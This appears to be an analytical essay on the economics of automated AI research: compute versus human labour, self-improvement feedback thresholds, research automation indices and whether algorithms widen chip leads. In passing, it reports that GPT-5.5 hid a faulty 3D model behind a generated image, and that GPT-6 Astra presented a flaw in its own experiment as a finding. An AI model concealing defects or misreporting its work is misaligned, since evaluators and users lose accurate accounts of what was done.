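It is hard to separate the effects of labour and compute using ordinary company records, since laboratories increase both at once. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) propose that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of each and compare their progress. If a team with twice the researchers and the same compute did hardly better, that would suggest that labour and compute are complements. Such a trial would be expensive, but using AI labour in place of human labour could make it cheaper.

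Another useful test would be to develop algorithms on small models and then try them in much larger training runs. If most of the gains carried over, a shortage of frontier-scale experiments would matter less. But the last stage takes about as much compute as a frontier training run, and few organisations have that much.

Cunningham and colleagues list randomised trials among the data they would like to have, so this evidence was still missing in September 2026. They call the existing estimates from laboratory data inconclusive, and their co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, who produced those estimates. As a cheap substitute, they propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

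### Two laboratories with the same model

Much of this uncertainty doesn't matter for a race between laboratories. Suppose AI does all the research, and two laboratories, Small and Large, have the same model. Small has 100,000 H100-equivalents for research and Large has 1 million. Each uses 80% of its chips for experiments and 20% to run automated researchers. Suppose also that labour is measured by the chips it runs on, and that experiment compute and labour have equal weights in the CES formula.

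| Elasticity of substitution | Small's research input | Large's research input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.83 | 38,000 | 381,000 |
| 1 | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| 2.58 | 46,000 | 461,000 |

Large has ten times Small's research input in every row, including the rows for Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. Chips supply both the labour and the experiments, so Large has ten times as much of each. Because the CES function has constant returns to scale, multiplying both by ten also multiplies research input by ten.

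Small can run more AI researchers only by taking chips away from experiments. With an elasticity of 0.83, its best option is to split its chips evenly between the two, which raises its research input from 38,000 to 50,000. Giving 95% of the chips to researchers would cut research input to about 18,000, because too little compute would be left for experiments. Large can also use any better split that Small finds.

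The elasticity does affect the comparison in one case, if Large uses its extra compute to train a model ten times the size of Small's. Each of Large's frontier-scale experiments would then need ten times as much compute, so it could run no more of them than Small could. If labour can't replace these experiments, Large's research would be no faster than Small's, and its advantage would be the larger model.

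Ten times the research input also need not mean ten times the pace. Researchers duplicate one another's work, and some discoveries have to wait for others. Whitfill and Wu include this in their equation for the improvement of algorithms:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the efficiency of the algorithms, F is research input from the CES formula, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ determines whether past progress makes new progress easier or harder, and λ, which is at most 1, measures how well research divides among many workers. With equally good algorithms, ten times the research input makes progress 10^λ times as fast.

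| λ | Large's pace relative to Small's | Time Large needs for Small's first year of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 1.2 months |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 2.4 months |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 3.8 months |
| 0.3 | 2 times | 6 months |

Nobody has measured λ for automated researchers. Greenblatt and Lifland use 0.7 for staff growth from 800 to 4,000 and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000, but they chose those values to make a thought experiment fair. If 0.3 is about right for very large workforces, a tenfold advantage in chips only doubles the pace of research. A λ that low would help Small much more than adding AI researchers would.

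Large would stay ahead in pace by the same factor as both laboratories improved. Better algorithms let each laboratory run more researchers per chip, so at any level of efficiency Large has ten times the research input that Small has at that level. Large therefore goes through the same stages as Small 10^λ times as fast, again for any elasticity.

The elasticity does affect whether those stages come faster and faster. Whitfill and Wu work out when improvement becomes explosive with a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, φ + λ must be greater than 1, which they think possible. If σ is below 1, compute eventually caps research input, and φ alone must be greater than 1. If φ were that high, human researchers could have set off the explosion without AI, which they find fairly implausible.

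Acceleration in turn affects how far ahead the faster laboratory gets. Suppose λ is 0.5, so that Large works 3.2 times as fast as Small, and both start with algorithms of efficiency 1. If Small triples its efficiency in a year by steady exponential growth, Large reaches about 32, almost eleven times Small's level. If bottlenecks instead hold progress to a constant amount each month and Small again reaches 3, Large reaches only 7.3, less than two and a half times Small's level.

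### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues look for the point at which AI systems would make AI progress accelerate without more people or chips. They multiply three numbers, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

The first number is the return to research, or how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort. Its estimated value is 1, because both appear to have roughly tripled each year. The second is how much research effort increases as AI becomes more capable. The estimate for this one has almost no direct evidence behind it. The third is how much capability rises as algorithms improve, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests. Its estimated value is about 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds around 0.065 ECI points.

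The condition then holds if one more ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15%, because 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15. To estimate how close laboratories are to that threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, while early estimates of the productivity gain for 2025 were not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to 9% a point, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. At 9%, each 1% gain in efficiency eventually leads to a further gain of about 0.6%, so the effect shrinks with each round.

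The calculation depends heavily on uncertain inputs. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when everything from training methods to later improvements is counted. If that is right and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold drops to about 7%, and 9% would be above it. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than the paper assumes, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

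Cunningham and colleagues think AI's effect on research has been growing, so an average over 16 points may understate the effect of the next point. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold and concludes that a laboratory could cross it before progress visibly speeds up. Acceleration could also be brief, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If AI improves some algorithms but not others, the rest come to limit the whole system.

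Their model also includes a feedback loop in which better AI models earn a company more revenue, which it spends on more chips. They think this is already happening at individual firms. A laboratory with fewer chips can catch up this way if its products sell well enough and it can find chips to buy or rent.

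## What do human researchers and expert data still add?

In the comparison of Small and Large, AI did all the research. Until that happens, a laboratory also needs human researchers, and one with ten times as many chips rarely has ten times as many researchers. The value of the extra chips during this period therefore depends on how much of the work AI can do.

### The ceiling set by work only people can do

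Tadepalli (2026), of the research organisation GovAI, treats AI research as a long list of tasks in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Capability is the share of tasks, α, that AI can do, and people have to do the rest. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does on its tasks per unit of compute. Multiplying efficiency by the laboratory's compute gives effective compute, X, which Tadepalli measures in the same units as human labour, L. If L is 1, an X of 100 means that the chips supply 100 times as much labour as the staff.

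He assumes that the tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1. If the laboratory assigns its people and chips in the best way, its research capacity is

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This holds while α is below X/(L + X). Above that, AI can do so many tasks that it has little labour for each one. People then go back to helping with automated tasks, and R is L + X.

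As X grows without limit, the first term in the formula vanishes and R approaches L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)). Human-only tasks set this limit, and a laboratory cannot exceed it by adding chips. The table uses Tadepalli's main value for σ, 0.61, and sets L to 1, so R would be 1 for the staff alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | X = 10 | X = 100 | X = 1,000 | X without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
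| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 367 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | 134,000 |

Suppose two laboratories have the same number of staff, but one has an X of 10 and the other an X of 100. If AI can do half the tasks, having ten times the chips gives the second laboratory only 27% more research capacity. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the second laboratory has about six times the capacity of the first, and at 99% it has about nine times.

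Hiring becomes less valuable as more tasks are automated, while chips become more valuable. With an X of 100 and half the tasks automated, doubling the chips raises capacity from 5.5 to 5.6, while doubling the staff raises it to 10.5. With 99% automated, doubling the chips raises capacity from 101 to 200, while doubling the staff raises it to only 102.

For this laboratory, 1% more chips and 1% more staff are worth the same when AI can do about 86% of the tasks. That share would be 71% if X were 10, and 94% if X were 1,000. So a laboratory that already has many chips must automate more of its research before more chips are worth more than more staff. In this model, chips become decisive late, when people have only a small part of the work left.

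How late depends on σ, which nobody has measured well. Tadepalli considers values from 0 to 0.83, which give a ceiling of 2 to 59 when half the tasks are automated.

### How fast is the ceiling rising?

Tadepalli built the model to test whether AI research could keep accelerating with chips and staff held fixed. For that to happen, each doubling of cumulative research effort must at least double efficiency, or the supply of AI labour won't keep up as ideas get harder to find. Each doubling must also at least double the ceiling, or human-only tasks will hold research back.

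For efficiency, he estimates that the work AI does per unit of compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of frontier laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86. Their ratio is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1.

Measuring capability is harder because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to software. He concludes from how long people took on 96 of METR's tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still do. These estimates put the ratio for capability at 3.45, well above 1.

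All these inputs are uncertain, so he drew 200,000 random combinations of them. Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that the 49% isn't the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published estimates. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

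His figures also give a rough idea of how quickly chips could become decisive. Going from 50% of tasks to 99% would take 4.3 doublings of the time horizon, or about a year and a half at the pace since 2023. Given the range he allows for the mix of long and short tasks, it could take between one and four years. But the calculation assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI. Choosing what to study next may take a good researcher an afternoon, and AI could still be bad at it when it can do programming tasks that take a person a month.

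The model counts only the compute used to run automated researchers, not the compute used for experiments or for training new models. Human researchers need experiments too, so chips probably matter more at low levels of automation than the table suggests. And if nothing can replace experiments near the frontier, as one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates implies, a large supply of AI labour would achieve less than its size suggests.

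### How much of the work has AI taken over?

The closest thing to a measurement of α is the index of research automation that Anthropic introduced in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted its model development work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had taken it over. The ratings use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement).

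Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading the work (AL4) means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, AI may do large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5.

It is hard to say which of these levels should count as a task that AI can do. If AL4 is enough, α is 26%, and with σ at 0.61 even unlimited compute would multiply research capacity only about 2.2 times. If AL3 is enough, α is at least 90% and the ceiling is about 370 times. On the strictest reading, α is zero because people still supervise everything. One company's index is therefore consistent with extra chips adding almost no labour or a great deal of it.

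Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of letting AI evaluate AI-generated work, and that no standard method exists. The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on 240 paid freelance projects, illustrates this risk. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's. When the index's developers tried AI judges instead, the judges' score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost three times too high, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The AI judges did rank the models correctly, which suggests that the rise in Anthropic's index is more trustworthy than its level.

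Outsiders can't easily check how much AI contributes to a company's research. METR had inside access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained quite unsure what to make of it. Anthropic had even less evidence in February, when it judged that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

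The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported is also hard to convert into a rate of progress. The company estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making workers about five times as fast would be enough. If so, a true fourfold gain would nearly double the pace and be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner.

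Public code provides a little independent evidence. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2% of working days in mid-2025 and about 8% in mid-2026. The increase suggests that AI is giving real help with programming, though not with deciding what to program. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that existing evidence can't measure or forecast research automation, and that nearly all of that evidence depends on what companies choose to release.

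### What is left for people to do?

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says people still have an advantage in judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. It supports this claim with several tests.

Claude is already better than people when the goal is fixed. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code run four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026.

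In another test, Anthropic gave the agents more freedom and asked them how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

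Anthropic also tried to test judgement directly. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked other Claude models what they would have done. The best model suggested a better next step than the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This shows that models have improved at such decisions. But because the test included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, and another copy of Claude did the judging, it can't show that models have better judgement than researchers.

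Outside the laboratories, Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In an October edition of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart describe six models attempting 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee, and that every piece of work would have needed revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported this as a finding about the models. A model that mistakes a flaw in its own experiment for a finding needs supervision, however fast it works.

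Hong reported the same outcome for the November test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Epoch's staff write about AI, so their tasks are a poor guide to the engineering work of a frontier laboratory, where AI does best. The missing third may also be the hardest part of the job, so 65% doesn't mean that AI is two-thirds of the way to doing it. Still, AI is taking over some of the work. Hong and her colleagues dropped one chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

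People also still check AI's work, and there is more to check as AI produces more. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. Anthropic also uses AI reviewers, and estimates that they would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

Some of the work left to people may take little time. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that great new ideas arrive years apart. It imagines people spending their time on the few per cent of the work that sets direction. In Tadepalli's model, reserving 5% of tasks for people would reduce the research capacity of a laboratory with an X of 100 only from 101 to 91.

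That result depends on weighting tasks by the hours they take. If one good decision about what to try next can save months of compute, the hours spent on it understate its importance, and more hours from an ordinary researcher wouldn't replace it. People with unusually good judgement could then determine which laboratory leads until AI matched them, even though they did very little of the work.

### What does researchers' pay show?

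In 2023, when AI could do little research, CSET surveyed more than 400 AI researchers for its report *The Main Resource is the Human*. They generally rated skilled people as more important to their projects than large amounts of compute. But the survey covered the whole field, and most AI researchers have never worked on a frontier model.

Pay since then seems to support them. In 2025, the *New York Times* reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years. A company probably wouldn't pay a researcher that much if it thought people were about to become irrelevant, unless it expected to earn the money back very quickly.

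But high pay may also reflect the compute a researcher directs. Epoch AI's latest estimate puts Anthropic's compute costs at close to $40 billion a year. If half of that goes to research, someone whose decisions make research compute 1% more productive is worth $200 million a year. Meta's offer comes to about $62 million a year, which a researcher at a laboratory with that budget would justify by making research compute 0.3% more productive. At a laboratory with a hundredth of the budget, the same improvement would be worth about $600,000.

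On this reading, pay has risen because budgets have, not necessarily because researchers have become scarcer or better. It still implies that people matter. Their judgement is worth so much because nothing else at the laboratory can replace it, as in the rows of the table where AI can't do all the work. But it doesn't suggest that a laboratory could do without the chips, since the same researcher would be worth far less without them.

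High pay is harder to interpret because labs have other reasons to hire from rivals. A recruit may know how a rival trains its models, and the rival loses a researcher. We can also infer little about what most researchers earn from a few enormous offers. If pay fell while compute budgets kept growing, that would be more informative, because it would suggest AI had started making the decisions people are now paid to make. Today's high pay fits Restrepo's prediction of a temporary premium for work AI can't yet do, but it also fits a lasting need for human judgement.

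### Who supplies the practice?

People also provide the material that models learn from. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Each task needs an environment, made up of a problem, the tools to work on it and a way to score the result. Some start-ups specialise in building these. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) reports that one of them, Mechanize, describes an environment as a week's work by an engineer to correct a single weakness seen in a frontier model.

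Writing tasks in specialised fields takes specialists. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) worked with 14 specialised data companies to make 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, biology and law for the GDPx benchmark (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). Those tasks are for testing models, but training tasks in the same fields need the same sort of knowledge. Human experts are also needed to judge the answers. In the Remote Labor Index, an evaluator has to open a design in professional software to see whether it is any good. GPT-5.5 once covered up a faulty 3D model with an attractive picture from an image generator, which a judge could discover only by inspecting the 3D model.

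Expert tasks strongly affect how good a model becomes, but they may give a laboratory less of an advantage over its rivals, because suppliers can sell them to any developer with enough money. Data from a laboratory's own users is harder for competitors to get. It shows what people ask for, where the model fails and how they correct it. Data from the outside world is the slowest to collect, and running more chips doesn't speed it up. For example, a company must wait to learn whether a product sells, or an army whether a drone design works.

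### Would automated AI research make AI good at everything else?

Reed builds his argument on that last kind of data. He accepts that AI may automate AI research, but denies that this would quickly produce a superintelligence that is good at everything. He thinks AI systems become good at what they practise, and that laboratories lack the data these systems would need to practise most jobs.

Programming is an exception because the internet contains the work itself, while for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on those to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Better algorithms could help a model learn more from each example, but they can't help if there are no examples. He guesses that without the internet, it would have taken tens of billions of hours of human work to make AI as good at programming as it is now.

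AI could make its own data and environments. Building an environment is largely programming, so an AI system might do an engineer's week of work in an hour and repeat it thousands of times. In AI research, a laboratory can also use its chips to get real feedback, by training a small model with a new method and seeing whether it learns better, without asking an expert or waiting for a customer. Much of the case for stockpiling therefore stands despite Reed's argument. Two laboratories could race to automate AI research with their chips even if neither could teach its models to run a business.

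Reed thinks made-up practice fails in other fields because an AI system can't tell whether the practice resembles the real task. Even in programming, people who maintain software would reject almost half the solutions that an automatic grader accepted on SWE-bench, a well-known programming test. A laboratory's scores might therefore rise while its models got no better at the work. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. The same thing can happen within AI research, where a method that succeeded for Anthropic's agents did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

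He adds that some information doesn't exist until people act. Customers reveal what they want by choosing, so even a perfect simulation would have nothing to copy. He also doesn't think AI could get round this by learning on the job. Automated researchers would need to test learning methods on a wide range of real problems to find out which works best in unfamiliar situations.

*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* offers another possible explanation for AI's uneven record. It argues that other fields lag because AI labs are concentrating on AI research and, except to raise money, have little reason yet to automate anything else. Once research gains slowed, the labs could turn their improved systems to other work, where progress might be fast. The data Reed considers missing might then turn out to be data nobody had tried hard to collect.

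There is also some evidence that skills spread beyond what a model has practised. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at controlling physical robots, including on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. The model also did better than most specialised systems on a test with a simulated two-armed robot. These results challenge the view of Reed, who had seen no convincing sign of such transfer from reinforcement learning. But Anthropic is describing its own product, and related training could have helped.

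Reed calls his claim about missing data partly a guess, and he doesn't estimate how long the delay would be. A one-year delay would matter to a laboratory planning its chip purchases, but the laboratory would still have almost as much reason to want more chips than anyone else. A delay of decades would make leadership in AI research much less valuable, because the laboratory would have few other uses for its lead.

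If he is right, a laboratory will also need chips to serve customers, since it learns from them only while they use its models. Some of the compute that seems lost to research would then provide practice that automated researchers can't create. A laboratory that moved all its chips to research would lose that practice, while one with more chips could do research and still serve customers.

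## Do better algorithms shrink or widen a hardware lead?

Small and Large, the two laboratories in the earlier examples, had equally good algorithms and differed only in their chips. As algorithms improve, a given capability takes less compute, so Small can soon reach capabilities that only Large could reach before. Large can use the same improvements, however, so they don't necessarily favour Small.

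### Easier access and higher performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. For example, training a program to classify images from the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given investment buys better performance. The paper adapts this distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020), which applied it to training data.

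Suppose a university has 1,000 H100-equivalents, Small has 100,000 and Large has 1 million. With today's algorithms, a developer needs 500,000 to train a model with a new capability, X. The table converts each fleet into the number of H100-equivalents that would do the same work with today's algorithms.

| Efficiency compared with today | University | Small | Large | Who can reach X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
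| 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | Large |
| 10 times | 10,000 | 1 million | 10 million | Small and Large |
| 1,000 times | 1 million | 100 million | 1 billion | All three |

A tenfold gain in efficiency lets Small reach X, but it also lets Large do ten times as much as before, so Large's advantage over Small remains tenfold in every row.

Faster progress does shorten the time Small needs to reach Large's present level, though Large will have advanced further by then. If efficiency triples each year and Small buys no chips, reaching that level takes 2.1 years. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho guesses that software progress is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The wait would then be one year, or anywhere from seven months to 3.3 years.

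A developer with less compute can catch up if better performance adds little beyond some point. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so more compute now gains a developer almost nothing on that task. Pilz and colleagues point out that even near such a limit, a developer with more chips can run more copies of its system. Those extra copies would be a large advantage in automated research. Pilz and colleagues also expect a slight lead to be very valuable wherever the aim is to beat an opponent, as in financial trading.

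### Algorithms that help large laboratories more

A better algorithm can multiply a larger laboratory's effective compute by more than a smaller one's. Suppose the gain grows with the cube root of the compute a laboratory uses, and the algorithm makes Small's chips ten times as productive. Large has ten times as many chips, so its chips become about 21.5 times as productive. Large then performs as if it had about 21.5 times as much compute as Small, or about 215 times as much if Small misses the improvement.

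*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern among the improvements to language models between 2012 and 2023. Ho and others had estimated that training became 22,000 times as efficient over those years. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without various improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. Together, the improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so some of the improvements overlapped.

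They then trained models with up to 29 million parameters to see whether the gains grew with compute. Most didn't. The main exception was the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, which processes a whole passage at once and underlies today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the researchers required more accurate predictions. When they extrapolated the trends to the compute used for notable models in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers alone gave a 352-fold gain.

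The other exception was a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues published one in 2020, based on small models, but following it meant training on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022 with a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. The two rules work about equally well at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but their results diverge for larger models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction had produced a 3.7-fold gain by 2023.

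Everything else contributes a further factor of 2.6, which brings the total gain to about 3,360-fold. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. A developer using only 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny amount of computation, might have gained 20-fold from the same ideas. That is less than the 32-fold that Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips, would give in ten years.

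These totals depend on extending curves far beyond the experiments. Ho, who reviewed an earlier version of the paper, objected that it extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. He also thinks better training data explains much of the progress, since capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. It is less clear that better data helps large laboratories more.

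The results also make past rates of progress a poor guide for a laboratory with a fixed number of chips. If developers keep building larger Transformers of the same design, Gundlach and colleagues find that efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers. Some of the tenfold annual progress in Ho's estimate may likewise come from growing compute, in which case Small would take longer than a year to reach Large's present level.

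### How large an experiment does a good idea need?

An algorithm that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small test. Small tests can also make an algorithm look too good. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A laboratory that can run larger tests should make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

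*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), sorts seven well-known algorithms by whether they depend on compute and estimates their gains from published results. It is the basis for Josephson's claim, mentioned earlier, that the most valuable improvements need the most compute. It classes four of the algorithms as compute-dependent, including the Transformer (a 20- to 50-fold gain) and mixture of experts (7- to 11-fold), which uses only part of the model for each token. The three it classes as compute-independent had gains of at most 1.7-fold in the number of operations, although one of them also made training run faster.

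They then added five of the algorithms to a small language model in two sizes and trained each version for 50,000 steps. A gain of 2 means the model reached the same prediction quality in half the steps, and a gain below 1 means the algorithm slowed training.

| Algorithm | Expected to depend on compute? | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Yes | 0.67 | 0.93 |
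| Sparse attention | Yes | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | No | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | No | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | No | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three together | No | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Multi-query and sparse attention, which use fewer computing resources than standard attention to relate tokens to one another, made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues take this as support for their classification.

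The evidence is thin, though. The experiment tested only two compute-dependent algorithms, and by the reported gains, neither beat the ordinary model at either size. It didn't compare the Transformer with an older design or test mixture of experts, although those two account for the largest claimed gains. Multi-query attention is mainly meant to make a finished model run faster, which the experiment didn't measure. The combined gain from the three algorithms that were supposed to help at any scale also fell, from 3.48 to 1.80 in the larger model. The results may also contain an error, because sparse attention gave better predictions than the ordinary model at the larger size, which should have put its gain above 1.

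A more basic objection is that researchers can discover an algorithm in small experiments even if most of its benefit comes at scale. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that all the experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. The experiments ran on machines with eight GPUs. Training GPT-4 took at least 250,000 times as many operations.

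Barnett made similar estimates of the compute needed to develop 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's open models. Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of them. He counts only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and most later tests at scale. Compute per innovation is also growing about 2.5-fold a year, and he projects that a typical innovation will need around 1,000 H100s by 2028.

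Even then, Small would have enough compute to look for it. If Small kept 80,000 H100-equivalents for experiments, it could run 80 such projects at once, while Large could run 800. Small's main handicap would be having fewer attempts, unless the idea's benefit is visible only in tests too large for Small to run.

### Could a different kind of AI make existing chips sufficient?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doesn't expect language models to reach superintelligence, however much compute developers give them. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that someone will instead discover a kind of AI that learns more like the brain does. His main evidence is the human brain, whose design has to be simple enough to fit in a rather small genome. That same design served people on the African savannah and later produced science, computers and rockets. He infers that a powerful, fairly simple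 learning algorithm exists and that nobody has found it yet.

Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming GPU could train such an AI from scratch and run it at human speed, in which case tens of thousands of groups could afford to build one. He also guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas he reads AI 2027 as implying millions. In *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, he had already described a "massive compute overhang", meaning that the world has far more computing power than AGI will need once someone knows how to build it. On this view, whoever has the right idea wins, and having the most chips may not help much in finding it.

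Byrnes finds some support in the history of language models for the idea that a new approach could mature quickly. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that, apart from the Transformer, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. He attributes much of the other progress to better data and to fitting software to particular hardware. This suggests to him that researchers soon get close to the best a given approach allows. He doesn't consider the comparison strong evidence, and he notes that he has no experience training language models.

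The brain shows that intelligence can run on little power and learn from little data, but finding an algorithm that does this might still take a lot of compute. Suppose each candidate takes one GPU a month to test, and researchers have to try 10,000 candidates. A group with ten GPUs would need 83 years. Small could test them all in a month with a tenth of its chips, and Large could do the same with a hundredth of its chips. The group with ten GPUs would therefore be unlikely to succeed without a very good guess about which candidates to try, but Large would have little advantage over Small.

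Learning takes compute as well. A person needs about twenty years to become a capable adult, and an AI that needed as much experience would have to run much faster than a person to finish in a few months. That might take many GPUs. Byrnes would probably reply that the right algorithm will need less experience, but nobody can check that until the algorithm exists.

Chips would also matter again after the discovery, because they would limit how many copies of the new AI a laboratory could run. Even though a stockpile wouldn't have led to the discovery, it would be extremely valuable to a laboratory that obtained the algorithm. A great deal would therefore depend on whether the discoverer could keep the algorithm secret.

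### Inventing, copying and distilling

In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026), Ho examines how laboratories with at most a tenth of the leaders' compute, such as MiniMax and Z.ai, might compete. They can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the output of the leaders' models. Ho points out that each of these closes the gap only if it helps the laboratory with less compute more than it helps the leaders.

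A shortage of compute encourages invention. DeepSeek developed a form of attention that needs less memory and a method of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. A laboratory with small training runs also loses less if a risky idea fails. But the leaders can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. Ho estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. He adds that Google and OpenAI developed many of the most important innovations, including modern Transformer-based language models and models that reason before answering. The Transformer's inventors needed little compute, which weakens this evidence. Ho concedes this but still doubts that poorer laboratories will invent faster.

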